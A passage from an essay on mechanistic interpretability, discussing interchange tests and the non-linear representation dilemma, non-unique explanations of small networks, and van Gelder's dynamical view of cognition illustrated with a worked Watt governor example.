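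We can test whether h₁ is p by running the network on (1, 0, 1), where h₁ and the output are both 0. On (1, 1, 0), h₁ is 1, and inserting this value into the run on (1, 0, 1) changes the output to 1. The algorithm gives the same output, because p and c are now both 1. The network and the algorithm agree in this way for all 64 pairs of inputs.

Suppose someone claims that h₂ is q. On (1, 1, 0), the output is 0. On (0, 0, 1), h₂ is 1, but q is 0 because b is 0. After the exchange, the algorithm with q predicts 0, but the network outputs 1, so the claim fails.

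A more flexible mapping can rescue the claim about q. Its defender could define q using the inputs instead of the hidden units, as "b and c are both 1". Exchanging q then means replacing both b and c with their values from another run, and the output always matches the algorithm's prediction. But the network has not computed q at this stage, because the definition contains the operation that the network was supposed to perform.

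Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. They also reported perfect scores on interchange tests with language models that had random weights and could not do the task. This is possible because an interchange test sends information through the mapping in both directions. A sufficiently powerful mapping can compute the algorithm's variable itself and then find activations that make the network produce the required output.

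The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, and most researchers already use linear ones, which are weighted sums of activations. Sutter and colleagues point out that causal abstraction does not itself require linear mappings; the restriction rests on a separate assumption that networks represent things linearly. If that assumption is sometimes wrong, linear mappings will miss contents that the network uses. But if researchers allow more complicated mappings, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better fit. This dilemma, which gives the paper its title, leads Sutter and colleagues to conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without assumptions about how networks encode information.

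Researchers can also test a mapping on inputs they did not use to find it. This rules out mappings that only memorise a set of exchanges. It wouldn't rule out the definition of q in the example, which works for every input, so researchers also need to limit complexity.

Gurnee and colleagues' swaps satisfy both requirements fairly well. They are linear, and the researchers derived the directions from ordinary text, not from the questions used to test the swaps. A mapping of this kind can supply little of the computation attributed to the model.

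### More than one correct explanation

Even simple mappings do not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation. The researchers tried one strategy that looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour, and then interprets it. The other strategy starts with an algorithm and searches the network's activations for that algorithm's variables.

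Neither strategy gave a unique result. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and the same algorithm could match different sets of directions in its activations.

Redundancy can produce some of these competing explanations. Suppose that two hidden units both turn on when a and b are 1, and that either is enough to turn on the output. A circuit containing either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour. An account that includes both units and mentions the redundancy would resolve this case, but several algorithms that all pass the causal tests are harder to reconcile.

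Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. An explanation may be enough for practical purposes if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Those who think understanding requires a unique explanation could adopt stricter criteria or require several kinds of evidence to agree.

The results are a reason not to rely on a single decomposition when counting processes. If one explanation divides a network into two parts and an equally good one divides it into five, neither number is a fact about the network. But some claims do not depend on how researchers divide the network. In the networks that Havasi and colleagues trained on several unrelated images, changing one image should not change the answer for another. Anyone can check this without choosing internal variables, because the images and answers are outside the network. In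 a language model, different contents contribute to the same answer, so claims of separateness depend more on the chosen description.

### One trajectory instead of many processes

Tim van Gelder suggested giving up such internal divisions. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), he compared the mind with the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and the valve opens.

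An engineer could do the same job with a computer that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. These are distinct steps, and the measured speed is a representation that one step passes to the next. The governor has no such steps. The height of its arms and the speed of the engine constantly affect each other, and van Gelder thought that equations for how they change together described the governor better than any list of internal operations.

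A simplified version in discrete cycles shows what he meant. Let s be the amount by which the engine is too fast and a the height of the arms above their normal position. Suppose that

a′ = 0.5a + 0.5s

s′ = s − 0.5a

If the engine suddenly becomes too fast by 1, the two values change as follows.

| Cycle | Arms (a) | Speed (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
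| 4 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.28 | −0.28 |

The speed overshoots, swings back and eventually settles. The arms are at the same height in cycles 2 and 3, although the speed has halved, so their height alone does not show the current speed. The two values are also harder to separate than those of the earlier two-unit network, whose sum and difference each followed a rule of their own. Here no weighted sum of a and s does so, because the eigenvalues are not real numbers. By the test of independence, the arms and the engine form a single process, as van Gelder's view suggests.

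The dynamical view explains well how activity changes over time, including settling, oscillation and sensitivity to small changes. It accounts for the behaviour of Bowman and Su's two units, which oscillated or settled depending on the biases of other units. A description of either unit alone would not have been enough to predict this. Researchers who analyse trained recurrent networks already use much of this approach when they look for fixed points and limit cycles, which are concepts from the mathematics of dynamical systems.

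A system can follow a single trajectory and still contain separate processes. Any system has one overall state at a time, so its history is always one path through the space of possible states, even when the system is a server running a batch of 32 unrelated conversations. Whether the path splits into independent parts depends on the system's equations, and the governor's equations happen not to allow it.

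A description of the trajectory also leaves out what the states are about. It might record that replacing one direction in Claude's activations with another moves the final state to a different region, but it would not explain why the same replacement produces Beijing after a question about capitals and Chinese after a question about languages. That explanation has to mention France and China, or something that plays their role. Van Gelder's comparison with the governor also fits a standard transformer poorly, because there is no such mutual influence within a forward pass.

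In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, a commentary on van Gelder's position, Mitchell compared the dispute with one in evolutionary biology and argued that an account of cognition needs both kinds of theory. In her view, the important task is to explain how information-processing structures can emerge in a complex dynamical system.
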